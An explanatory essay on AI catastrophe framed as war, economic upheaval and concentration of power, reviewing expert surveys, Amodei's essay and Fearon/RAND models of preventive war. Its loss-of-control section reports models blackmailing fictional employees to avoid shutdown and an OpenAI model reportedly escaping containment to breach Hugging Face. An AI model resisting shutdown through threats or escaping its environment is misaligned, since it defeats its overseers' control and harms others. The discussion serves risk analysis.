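# AI risk as war, as economic upheaval and as concentration of power

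## Three kinds of catastrophe in writing about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating, programming or planning. For more than a decade, researchers, company heads and officials have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, which here means harm on the scale of a major war or a pandemic. Studies set different thresholds for catastrophe, so a figure for "catastrophic risk" means little unless the threshold is known. Some writers fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the warnings concern advanced AI, which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A few authors use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than any human.

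People who warn of an AI catastrophe often have different events in mind. Some foresee a war between states, some a collapse in income from work, and some the capture of political power by a few people. Framing is the choice of which harm, cause and comparison to put first when describing a risk. It affects which remedies people look to, such as deterrence and treaties for war, or taxes for lost wages.

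### A scenario for each

Suppose two rival states are building advanced AI and one is a year ahead. The lagging state believes the leader's systems will soon design weapons and break into computer networks better than any human staff could, and that its own army will then deter nobody. The leader promises not to exploit its lead, but the bargain fails because nothing will hold the leader to its promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. So the lagging state bombs the leader's data centres while it still can. This is a preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter rivals from trying to dominate AI, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

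In the economic scenario, the harm comes from falling wages rather than an attack. AI does office work for less than a clerk's or a lawyer's wage, and later robots undercut wages in warehouses and on building sites. People can still find work, but only at a wage that competes with the cost of running a machine. In an invented example, a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of companies, land and machines. After AI spreads, the country's income is 200, with 20 going to wages and 180 to owners. National income has doubled, but workers together earn a third of what they did, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has fallen from 60% to 10%.

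Now the government taxes the owners 50 and pays the money to workers. The workers then have 70, which is more than before AI, and the owners still have 130. Writers on AI use "redistribution" both for the market's shift of income from workers to owners and for the state's transfer of some of it back, so a sentence like "AI will bring massive redistribution" can describe either the harm or the remedy. From here on, "redistribution" means only transfers of income or wealth by the state, and "the shift of income to capital" means the market's movement of income from workers to owners.

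Power is concentrated, in the sense used here, when a small group gains control over others that courts, elections, strikes or rivals no longer check. For example, a head of government might run the army's drones, the police's surveillance and the ministries' paperwork through AI systems that he and a handful of associates control. Because he would no longer depend on soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refused to carry out earlier rulers' orders, he could ignore a court ruling, an election defeat or a general strike. Power can be concentrated through a coup, but people may also lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. This is called gradual disempowerment. In either case, the worst outcome is lock-in, an arrangement of power that can no longer be undone.

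### From Dafoe's clusters to Amodei's list

Political scientists had described most of this before chatbots made the subject popular. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe sorts the extreme risks into four clusters, drawing on a text he wrote in 2020. The first, "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", covers both economic upheaval and concentration of power, and Dafoe argues that one could lead to the other. A falling labour share, and labour markets where a few winners take most of the pay, could erode the relative equality on which democracy rests. AI-filtered communication could divide people further, and surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could then make a totalitarian state more robust.

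Great-power war is one of the three kinds, and AI could cause it in more than one way. AI could speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage, so that states stumble into a "flash war" that neither side wanted. A government could also choose war because AI gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, or because it greatly shifts power between states. Dafoe thinks security competition between great powers is among the hardest dynamics to govern.

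Dafoe's cluster on control is unusual because he treats AI that escapes its makers' intentions as a new case of an old political problem. Societies have never fully managed to keep armies, companies and parties in line with the people they serve, and he cites military coups and corporate malfeasance as examples of this failure. He expects the two problems to merge as AI strengthens some organisations more than others.

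The last cluster, "value erosion from competition", matches none of the three scenarios. A race for advanced AI pushes competitors to cut corners on safety. More generally, Dafoe argues, rivals come under pressure to give up anything valuable that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Present-day examples include privacy, sustainability and equality. Over the long run, he argues, ungoverned military and economic competition could pull the future towards whatever competes best, whether or not it is good for anyone, and lock in impoverished forms of life. This seems to be a cause of the other catastrophes rather than a separate one. None of the four clusters covers small attackers, such as a cult that uses AI to make a pathogen. Dafoe's actors are states, companies and whole societies.

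In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many leading researchers. The statement does not specify a cause, so signatories did not have to say whether extinction would come from a war, an engineered virus or AI systems beyond human control. Mass unemployment and permanent dictatorship could be terrible without bringing humanity close to extinction, so the statement does not cover economic upheaval or concentration of power. It mentions nuclear war only as a comparison, although AI might also cause a war.

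Three members of the same organisation, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), sort the risks by cause in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They list four: malicious use, which is intentional; an AI race, which arises from the environment that actors find themselves in; organisational risks, meaning accidents; and rogue AIs, where the fault lies inside the system. They also treat a permanent dystopian society as an existential risk, which brings back dictatorship after the 2023 statement had left it out.

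"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts harms by cause, so it places both war and mass unemployment under the AI race. Armies automate because rival armies do, until an accident escalates before anyone can step in, and companies replace their staff under the same kind of pressure. The paper's summary proposes safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. These might slow the race, but none of them transfers income, so they offer little to a reader whose main worry is wages.

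Hendrycks and colleagues classify concentration of power as malicious use, alongside bioterrorism. They open that chapter with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. They argue that governments frightened of such attacks might overcorrect by watching everybody and keeping AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could lead to a totalitarian regime. Such a regime might last longer than earlier dictatorships, which have often fallen at weak moments such as the dictator's death, because AI would give the leadership a continuity that no human ruler has. Dafoe reaches the same end state from lost wages rather than fear of terrorists, so preventing it would call for different precautions. None of his clusters corresponds to their chapter on accidents, which uses Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger* as its models.

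Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote his catalogue as the head of a frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January of that year, asks the reader to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, and it takes ten steps for every one that anybody else can take. What should a national security adviser worry about? Amodei gives five answers:

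- The country may have hostile aims of its own ("autonomy risks").
- It may obey terrorists ("misuse for destruction").
- It may obey a dictator or a rogue company ("misuse for seizing power").
- It may trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth ("economic disruption").
- It may change the world so fast that something else gives way ("indirect effects").

All of this depends on Amodei's forecast that AI at this level has a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance of arriving within the next few. He concedes that progress may be much slower.

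He discusses terrorism before the seizure of power, but says that the seizure of power probably deserves substantially more concern. His ranking of who might seize power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own industry. He returns to concentrated power when he discusses economic disruption. He worries that a few very rich people will steer government policy while ordinary citizens lose their leverage, because the economy no longer needs their work. Dafoe had already linked wages to democracy in the same way.

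Amodei fears that a state with powerful AI could overpower the rest, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter it. But he does not treat war between states as a separate category, and his five dangers do not include a frightened rival striking first. This omission matters because he advises denying China advanced chips and keeping democracies ahead, and a widening lead is what alarms the lagging state in the war scenario. His earlier and more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, offers little help here because its subject is the benefits of AI.

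*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which steps one nation takes to defend itself look like threats to another. On this view, a rival should be judged by whether it is aggressive beyond its borders, and an autocracy need not be. Amodei, by contrast, thinks a government that represses its own people with AI is already a danger, and he sees no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop building AI.

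Emphasis can also shift within months. In January Amodei gave cyberattacks a short passage because he thought they were much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and that defenders had a better chance of keeping up. In a later post he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, and his leading example was the cybersecurity threat from Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models.

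### Loss of control

War, economic upheaval and concentration of power can all happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Writers often contrast this risk with the other three, arguing either that it is far greater or that it distracts from them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of an AI system. The system may pursue a flawed measure of success to an extreme, or its goals may drift as its surroundings change. It may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and it may deceive the people who check on it. Amodei reports laboratory evidence for some of this. When experimenters told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and models from other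 major developers often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial because the set-up strongly encourages the bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps nobody has noticed, which is a fair reason to keep looking. The experiments show that the behaviour can occur but give little idea of how often it would in ordinary use.

Amodei lists this risk first and calls it real, but he rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks this understates the risk. He objects that the label "autonomy risks" plays down the central danger, and that Amodei writes as though AI would more or less stop improving once it reached the level of his geniuses.

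In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, by contrast, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein gives a low probability to a superintelligence that wrecks the world in pursuit of a misaligned goal, though he grants that the harm could be very great. He suspects that technical people prefer to focus on this risk because it alone seems solvable by hard thinking and good research, whereas the others are at least as much social and political. When he writes of humans losing control, he mostly means gradual disempowerment, in which people hand one decision after another to AI until they are passengers in their own society. He is not sure that this would be a dystopia.

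Sohl-Dickstein also rejects the idea that one must choose a single harm to worry about. He expects variants of many of these harms to occur together, and he proposes judging each by its probability, its severity and its effect on society's ability to handle whatever comes next. By the last test, job loss or a captured government could matter a great deal even to someone who cares only about extinction, because either could disable the institutions needed to prevent it.

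## How the size of each danger is measured

Sohl-Dickstein would judge each harm partly by its severity, but severity has no agreed unit. Most people would start by counting deaths. By that measure, a war between great powers comes first, because it could kill millions of people in a short time, and economic upheaval seems minor. In the invented country where wages fell from 60 to 20, nobody died on the day of the change, but poverty shortens lives, so the change would eventually cause some deaths.

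Economic upheaval could raise a country's total income while wages collapse, so it can look like a large gain or a disaster depending on which figure an economist uses. Tyranny is harder to measure in money, since a dictatorship can keep the economy growing. The dangers can also be compared by whether people can undo the harm. Countries have rebuilt after terrible wars, and a government can redistribute income for as long as voters can make it do so. Lock-in is, by definition, a concentration of power that nobody can undo, so by this measure a permanent tyranny would be the worst of the three even if it killed no one and kept everybody fed. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore rank the dangers in opposite orders if they use different measures.

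### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put many AI harms on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and had either two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to AI risk research. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The results came out in June 2026.

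The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated only those in which they claimed expertise. The panels are therefore much smaller than the total number of experts, with 84 people for weapons and cyberattacks, 80 for power centralisation, 68 for competitive dynamics and 66 for inequality and unemployment. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. A "20% chance of catastrophe" means that the experts on that panel put an average of 20 points on the top level.

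The same answers also give a severity score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a companion page to the study, gives the example of a risk with 20 points on level 1, 30 each on levels 2 and 3, 15 on level 4 and 5 on level 5. Multiplying each level by its share of the points and adding the results gives a score of 2.55 (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25).

To keep the levels comparable, the researchers described each one in ten areas of harm, including civil rights, privacy and damage to infrastructure. Three of the ten matter most here:

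| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
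| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The chances of catastrophe by 2030 for the risks closest to this subject were:

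| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | estimate: 11% to 20% | 11% |

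"Dangerous capabilities" means AI with skills such as deception or weapon design that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. "Misalignment" is the category closest to loss of control. The business-as-usual range for inequality and unemployment is inferred from the 11% figure with mitigation. Mitigation should only lower the figure, so the range starts at 11%. The largest drops that Saeri and colleagues report are 8 to 10 points, so the range ends near 20%.

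The intervals overlap so much that the order of the risks is uncertain. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the panel, so they show how much the average depends on who answered, but a panel whose members agree can still be wrong. The severity scores are even closer together, at 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, for competitive dynamics and for weapons and cyberattacks, and 3.47 for power centralisation. The percentages can't be added up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for that probability, and they point out that catastrophes would probably be correlated.

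In the mitigation scenario, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by 10 points but the one for power centralisation fell by only 7. One panellist explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means. That is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The researchers described the scenario in a single sentence to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have pictured measures as different as an international treaty and a company's voluntary code. The researchers also acknowledge that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall.

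### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

An outcome reaches the top level of the scale if it meets any one of several conditions. An expert who put 20 points there may have been thinking of a million deaths, a 100-billion-dollar loss or the end of privacy, and the answer does not show which. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out these alternatives and reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". The study does not support that reading, because some of those points may reflect financial losses.

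The scale sets deaths beside financial losses, and the price this implies for a life varies between levels. At the upper end of "substantial", 99 casualties sit beside $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the upper end of "severe", a million deaths sit beside $10 billion, or $10,000 each. The threshold for "catastrophic" implies $100,000 each. Financial harms therefore reach the higher levels much more easily than harms that kill. Several experts wrote that cybercrime or AI-assisted fraud had already passed the financial threshold for the top level. The researchers had already raised that threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks were causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

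The effect on the economic account is large. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion between them. The scale would call this loss catastrophic, although it is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year and could happen on the way to a flourishing society. The 11% for inequality and unemployment could therefore refer to a bad recession in one industry, and we can learn little from it about the collapse in income from work that writers on AI fear. Another panellist asked whether experts should measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. The instructions did not specify this, and the choice matters a great deal for unemployment, since people also lose jobs in years without any new technology.

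The scale probably understates the danger of tyranny. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. If it does, and if every catastrophe is exactly as bad as its threshold, the 21% chance of a weapons or cyberattack catastrophe is an expected loss of 210,000 lives, while the 18% chance of a power centralisation catastrophe is equivalent to an expected loss of 18 million. Power centralisation would then outweigh weapons and cyberattacks by a factor of about 86, despite its lower probability. The comparison is crude, but it shows how much the ranking depends on one line of the rubric.

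Even that calculation assumes that the 18% is a chance of tyranny, which is doubtful. The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition covers resources and inequality as well as power. One expert justified a "severe" rating by imagining that large AI companies would squeeze out new ones and wipe out their investors. Another pointed to how much of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, its ten biggest members make up. Neither example involves a ruler whom courts and elections cannot remove. The category mixes economic and political dangers, so it overlaps with "inequality and unemployment".

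None of the 24 risks is war between states. Competitive dynamics comes closest, since its definition includes "state-like actors" in a race, but the harm it covers is the release of unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to build or use weapons, from a government's autonomous weapons programme to a lone attacker with off-the-shelf tools. If a frightened government bombed a rival's data centres with ordinary missiles, the attack would fit neither definition. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". War is one of those other risks, but the study did not list it separately.

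Some panellists counted war anyway, under other categories. One included the casualties of AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities. Another included the cost of the Ukraine war under the loss of a shared reality, reasoning that people who cannot agree on facts end up fighting. The study therefore reflects some concern about war, but this is spread over several categories and cannot be separated out, so the study cannot show whether war is a smaller or larger danger than tyranny.

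### Forecasters with a higher bar

Forecasting tournaments, in which specialists and practised forecasters estimate the probability of future events, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournaments that defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

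Much of the gap must come from the threshold, since a disaster that killed two million people would count in one exercise and not in the other. Some of it comes from who answered, because specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. The Delphi study also allowed volunteers, who may worry more than their colleagues, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 took part. Separating the two causes would require asking the same people about both thresholds.

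Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. Its threshold is far lower than theirs for deaths and higher for money, so the agreement does little to support a forecast of a million deaths.

They also argue that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks they cite come from American agencies responsible for dams. Engineers can check an estimate for a dam against the record of other dams, but the researchers say the Delphi figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A belief that strong among informed people is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but it does not show that AI has exceeded the kind of risk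 limit that engineers set for dams.

### Ranking by evidence

A sceptic may prefer to rank dangers by how much of each has already happened. El Louadi (2025) does this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a reply to two publications that predicted superintelligence would destroy or sideline humanity. His first level, "observable", contains lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of power. His second, "speculative", contains misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, using each improvement to make the next. He also judges how tractable each problem is, rating job loss high and concentration of power low. War does not appear on either level.

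El Louadi argues for the second level on the grounds that, through 2025, nobody had observed what the doom scenarios require, namely sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in an AI system, or lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. His first chart shows AI progress following a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. But he says he computed that line from the growth of computing power and a known law relating computing power to performance, so it would have been smooth however the models performed. His second chart shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

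He also observes that people, not models, invented every new design of the period. But AI could still improve itself through the ordinary programming that fills much of an AI researcher's week, and Slattery names coding as one of the fastest-growing AI abilities.

Events in 2026 have weakened the premise about strategic behaviour. Axios reported that in July an OpenAI model broke containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. El Louadi described current systems as narrow statistical artefacts that lack the properties the catastrophic scenarios need, but a system that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company has at least some of those properties. The breach killed nobody and does not show that misalignment is beyond correction, so part of his third premise survives. But his second level must now include something that has been observed.

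The first level has the opposite weakness, because El Louadi counts forecasts there as observations. His figure for job loss, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is an estimate of exposure, and a worker in an exposed job may keep it. For the concentration of power, he cites four firms' control of 90% of computing power. That figure describes an industry, and a firm that owns most of the world's chips can still lose in court. He shows that these harms have begun, which does not establish whether they will grow into catastrophes.

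Each account rests on more than one kind of evidence. History offers many cases of war and dictatorship, and it shows that rising powers have alarmed their neighbours and that rulers have taken over democracies, but not how often either happens once AI is involved. Formal models, which matter most for war and wages, show that a mechanism is consistent and under which assumptions it works, but not how often those assumptions hold. Present data are strongest for the economic account, where statistics on employment and wages already exist, and they show changes far smaller than the feared one. Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, but it is weakest where there is no record to check it against. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement on power centralisation and misalignment than on risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Power centralisation may also be the hardest of the three dangers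 to reverse.

### What a permanent catastrophe would take

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper of October 2026, ask how anyone would establish that a harm had reached the extreme. They borrow the idea of failure-mode analysis, in which engineers trace how a fault spreads through a system and which barriers might stop it, though they assign no probabilities. They distinguish three endpoints:

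- **Human extinction:** nobody is left alive.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they can no longer preserve or rebuild what a viable future needs.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** people lose their influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of getting it back, possibly while remaining healthy and rich.

An AI failure would cause extinction only if it spread, attempts to stop it failed, and people then failed to survive and recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. A regional war, or even an unprecedented global disaster, does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Writers who treat AI risk as war sometimes move from "AI could start a great-power war" to "AI could end humanity" in a single sentence, but the first claim may be true, and the war terrible, even if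 the second is false.

Disempowerment happens more slowly. People first hand consequential decisions to AI, then lose real influence over them, then lose the means of taking them back. "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", the two write, since people may keep the right to overrule the system, the option of replacing it and institutions able to change the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to concentration of power. If one company supplied the AI for every ministry in a country, this would be alarming, but it would not be lock-in as long as a court could void the contract and a rival could take over the work. An advocate of the power account has to explain how the country would lose those options.

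Sienicki and Sienicki also give the worry about control a schematic form. They write C_AI(t) for what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) for the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor, restrain and stop them. The gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

and it widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. Even a widening gap need not mean disaster, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous.

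Their standard of proof is a useful check on anyone who infers a permanent outcome from a bad trend, but it is hard to apply to irreversible harms. Nobody can observe the final step, the loss of every way back, until it is too late to act, and perhaps not even then, since a regime that looks permanent may fall a generation later. The Delphi panel had the same difficulty when it estimated the chance of authoritarian lock-in by 2030. Anyone who waits for proof of the final step will never act against lock-in, so the practical evidence has to come from earlier steps, such as whether courts still bind the people who control the AI and whether anyone could still replace it.

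## Why a race for advanced AI could lead to war

The Delphi panel gave no estimate for war between states, so the fear of an AI war rests mostly on a theory of why states fight and on the record of past rivalries. The theory comes from the American political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". Fearon asked why some governments still go to war when war kills people and destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments could foresee the result, they could divide the disputed thing in the same proportions without fighting, and both would be better off.

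An invented example illustrates the puzzle. Two states dispute a strait that earns whoever holds it 1 a year in shipping fees. Both care more about the present than the future, so a payment next year is worth 0.9 of the same payment today, and one the year after is worth 0.81. Added up over this year and all future years, the fees are worth 10 today. If the states go to war, each has an even chance of winning the strait for good, and the war costs each of them 1, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Together they expect 8 from a strait worth 10, so the war wastes 2. Any deal that gives each state more than 4 is better for both than fighting, and an equal split gives each of them 5.

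Governments may still fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. A state knows things about its own forces that its rival does not, and it has reasons to bluff. If each side in the example thinks it has a 70% chance of victory, each expects 6 from war, and no division of 10 gives both at least 6. Some prizes are also hard to divide, though Fearon thought this was rarely decisive, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else. For AI, the most important explanation is the commitment problem, which arises when both sides expect the balance of power to change.

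### When the balance is about to change

Suppose one of the two states, the rising state, will have advanced AI next year and will then win a war with probability p′ instead of 0.5. If the other, the declining state, fights now, it can expect 5 − c, where c is its losses from fighting.

If it waits, the most the rising state can do for it this year is to hand over the whole year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state is stronger, and it will give up only as much as it must to avoid a war. That amount is what the declining state could then expect from fighting, 10(1 − p′) − c. If this is negative, the declining state would sooner give in than fight, so it gets nothing. Next year counts 0.9, so attacking now pays if

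5 − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(1 − p′) − c)

With a war cost of 1, attacking is worth 4, and the comparison looks like this:

| Rival's chance of winning next year | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Does attacking now pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.60 | No |
| 0.55 | 4.15 | No |
| 0.57 | 3.97 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1.90 | Yes |
| 0.90 or more | 1.00 | Yes |

The break-even point is just under 0.57, so a rise of about seven percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough for war. Both states would still prefer a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, to fighting. The rising state can promise one, but if its chance of winning has reached 0.80 by next year, it can then cut the declining state's share from 0.5 to 0.1, and the declining state will have no better choice than to accept.

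If the cost of war, c, is 4 or more, war is worth at most 1 to the declining state. It can get 1 by waiting, so it never gains by attacking. Below 4, the cost makes little difference. Raising it from 1 to 3 moves the break-even point only from 0.57 to 0.59. A higher cost makes attacking now less attractive, but it weakens the state's bargaining position next year almost as much, because a later war would cost it the same.

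The speed of the shift matters far more. If the rival's chance of victory rises from 0.50 to 0.80 over six years, at five percentage points a year, the rival can keep the peace by giving up 0.85 of the first year's prize and a little less each year after that, because no single year brings a loss large enough to make war worthwhile for the other state. If the same shift happens in a single year, the other state attacks.

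### The RAND study of preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AI could cause a shift of this kind. The study comes from RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the government. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly what "advanced AI" means here, than to stop a rival from gaining one.

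A leader whose rival is catching up is also a declining state, and it may be more dangerous than the frightened laggard that most people imagine bombing the leader. Suppose the monopolist in the example has a 90% chance of winning a war today. With a war cost of 1, attacking is the better choice if that chance will fall by just over two percentage points, while a state that starts at 50% would need a fall of nearly seven. The rival can offer at most the whole prize for this year, and the monopolist could already get most of that by force, so the rival can add little to persuade it not to attack.

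Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the study in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the RAND researchers name four variables:

- how large, fast and lasting leaders expect the shift in power to be;
- how well the available kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, whether through war or through extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

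The worked example contains most of these but not the last, because its rising state always exploits its strength. Suppose instead that the declining state thinks its rival might honour an equal split for good. In the case where the rival's chance of winning jumps to 0.80, attacking is worthwhile only if the declining state thinks the chance of exploitation is above about 42%. A little trust between governments can therefore prevent a war that a change in power would otherwise cause.

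The RAND researchers conclude that the danger of war is greatest if leaders believe AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever develops it first will gain a lasting advantage. The danger is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, because a lagging state then has time to catch up.

Because belief matters so much, Clark worries that advisers who convince leaders that AI is immensely powerful may make a preventive attack more likely. He notes that most people would find it crazy not to tell leaders, but he does not think that settles the matter. Still, staying silent seems riskier, because leaders will hear about AI from someone, and a government that learns late and in a hurry is more likely to overestimate the danger. An adviser who explains the technology's power can also explain how long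 armies take to absorb new tools, which offsets the alarm.

Exercises with human players fit the finding about beliefs. In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, participants recommended how the American government should respond to a new AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended in turn on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. An aggressive response could be a crash programme rather than a bombing raid, and participants did not face real consequences for their advice. The exercises show that beliefs about first-mover advantage change what people recommend, but not that a president would order a strike.

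### Fearon on his own model

Fearon himself doubts that advanced AI would shift power in the way the example supposes. He makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "AGI" for anything from current language models to superintelligence, so that his case does not depend on how far AI progresses.

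The obstacle is nuclear weapons. Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that these weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's small nuclear force makes an invasion far too dangerous, and the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons programme despite having thousands more warheads.

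Fearon compares pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as how strong its army is.

A state with advanced AI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. That takes thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also make the search harder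 by adding decoys. A missile shield would leave other routes open, and Fearon points out that smugglers who can bring in large quantities of drugs could presumably bring in a small bomb. To keep an AI from taking over its launch systems, the rival can disconnect them from outside networks and send orders using codes printed on paper.

Fearon also objects to how people argue about these scenarios. He argues that if writers can assume AI has any power that physics allows, no defence is good enough, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research by force. He concedes that highly effective, targeted mind control over a rival's officers would defeat his argument, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in a world where that was possible.

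In terms of the worked example, Fearon claims that when a nuclear state's vital interests are at stake, acquiring AI hardly raises a rival's chance of getting its way, and the losses from a full war are far above the level at which an attack stops being worthwhile. If he is right, a nuclear power that is behind in AI has little reason to panic.

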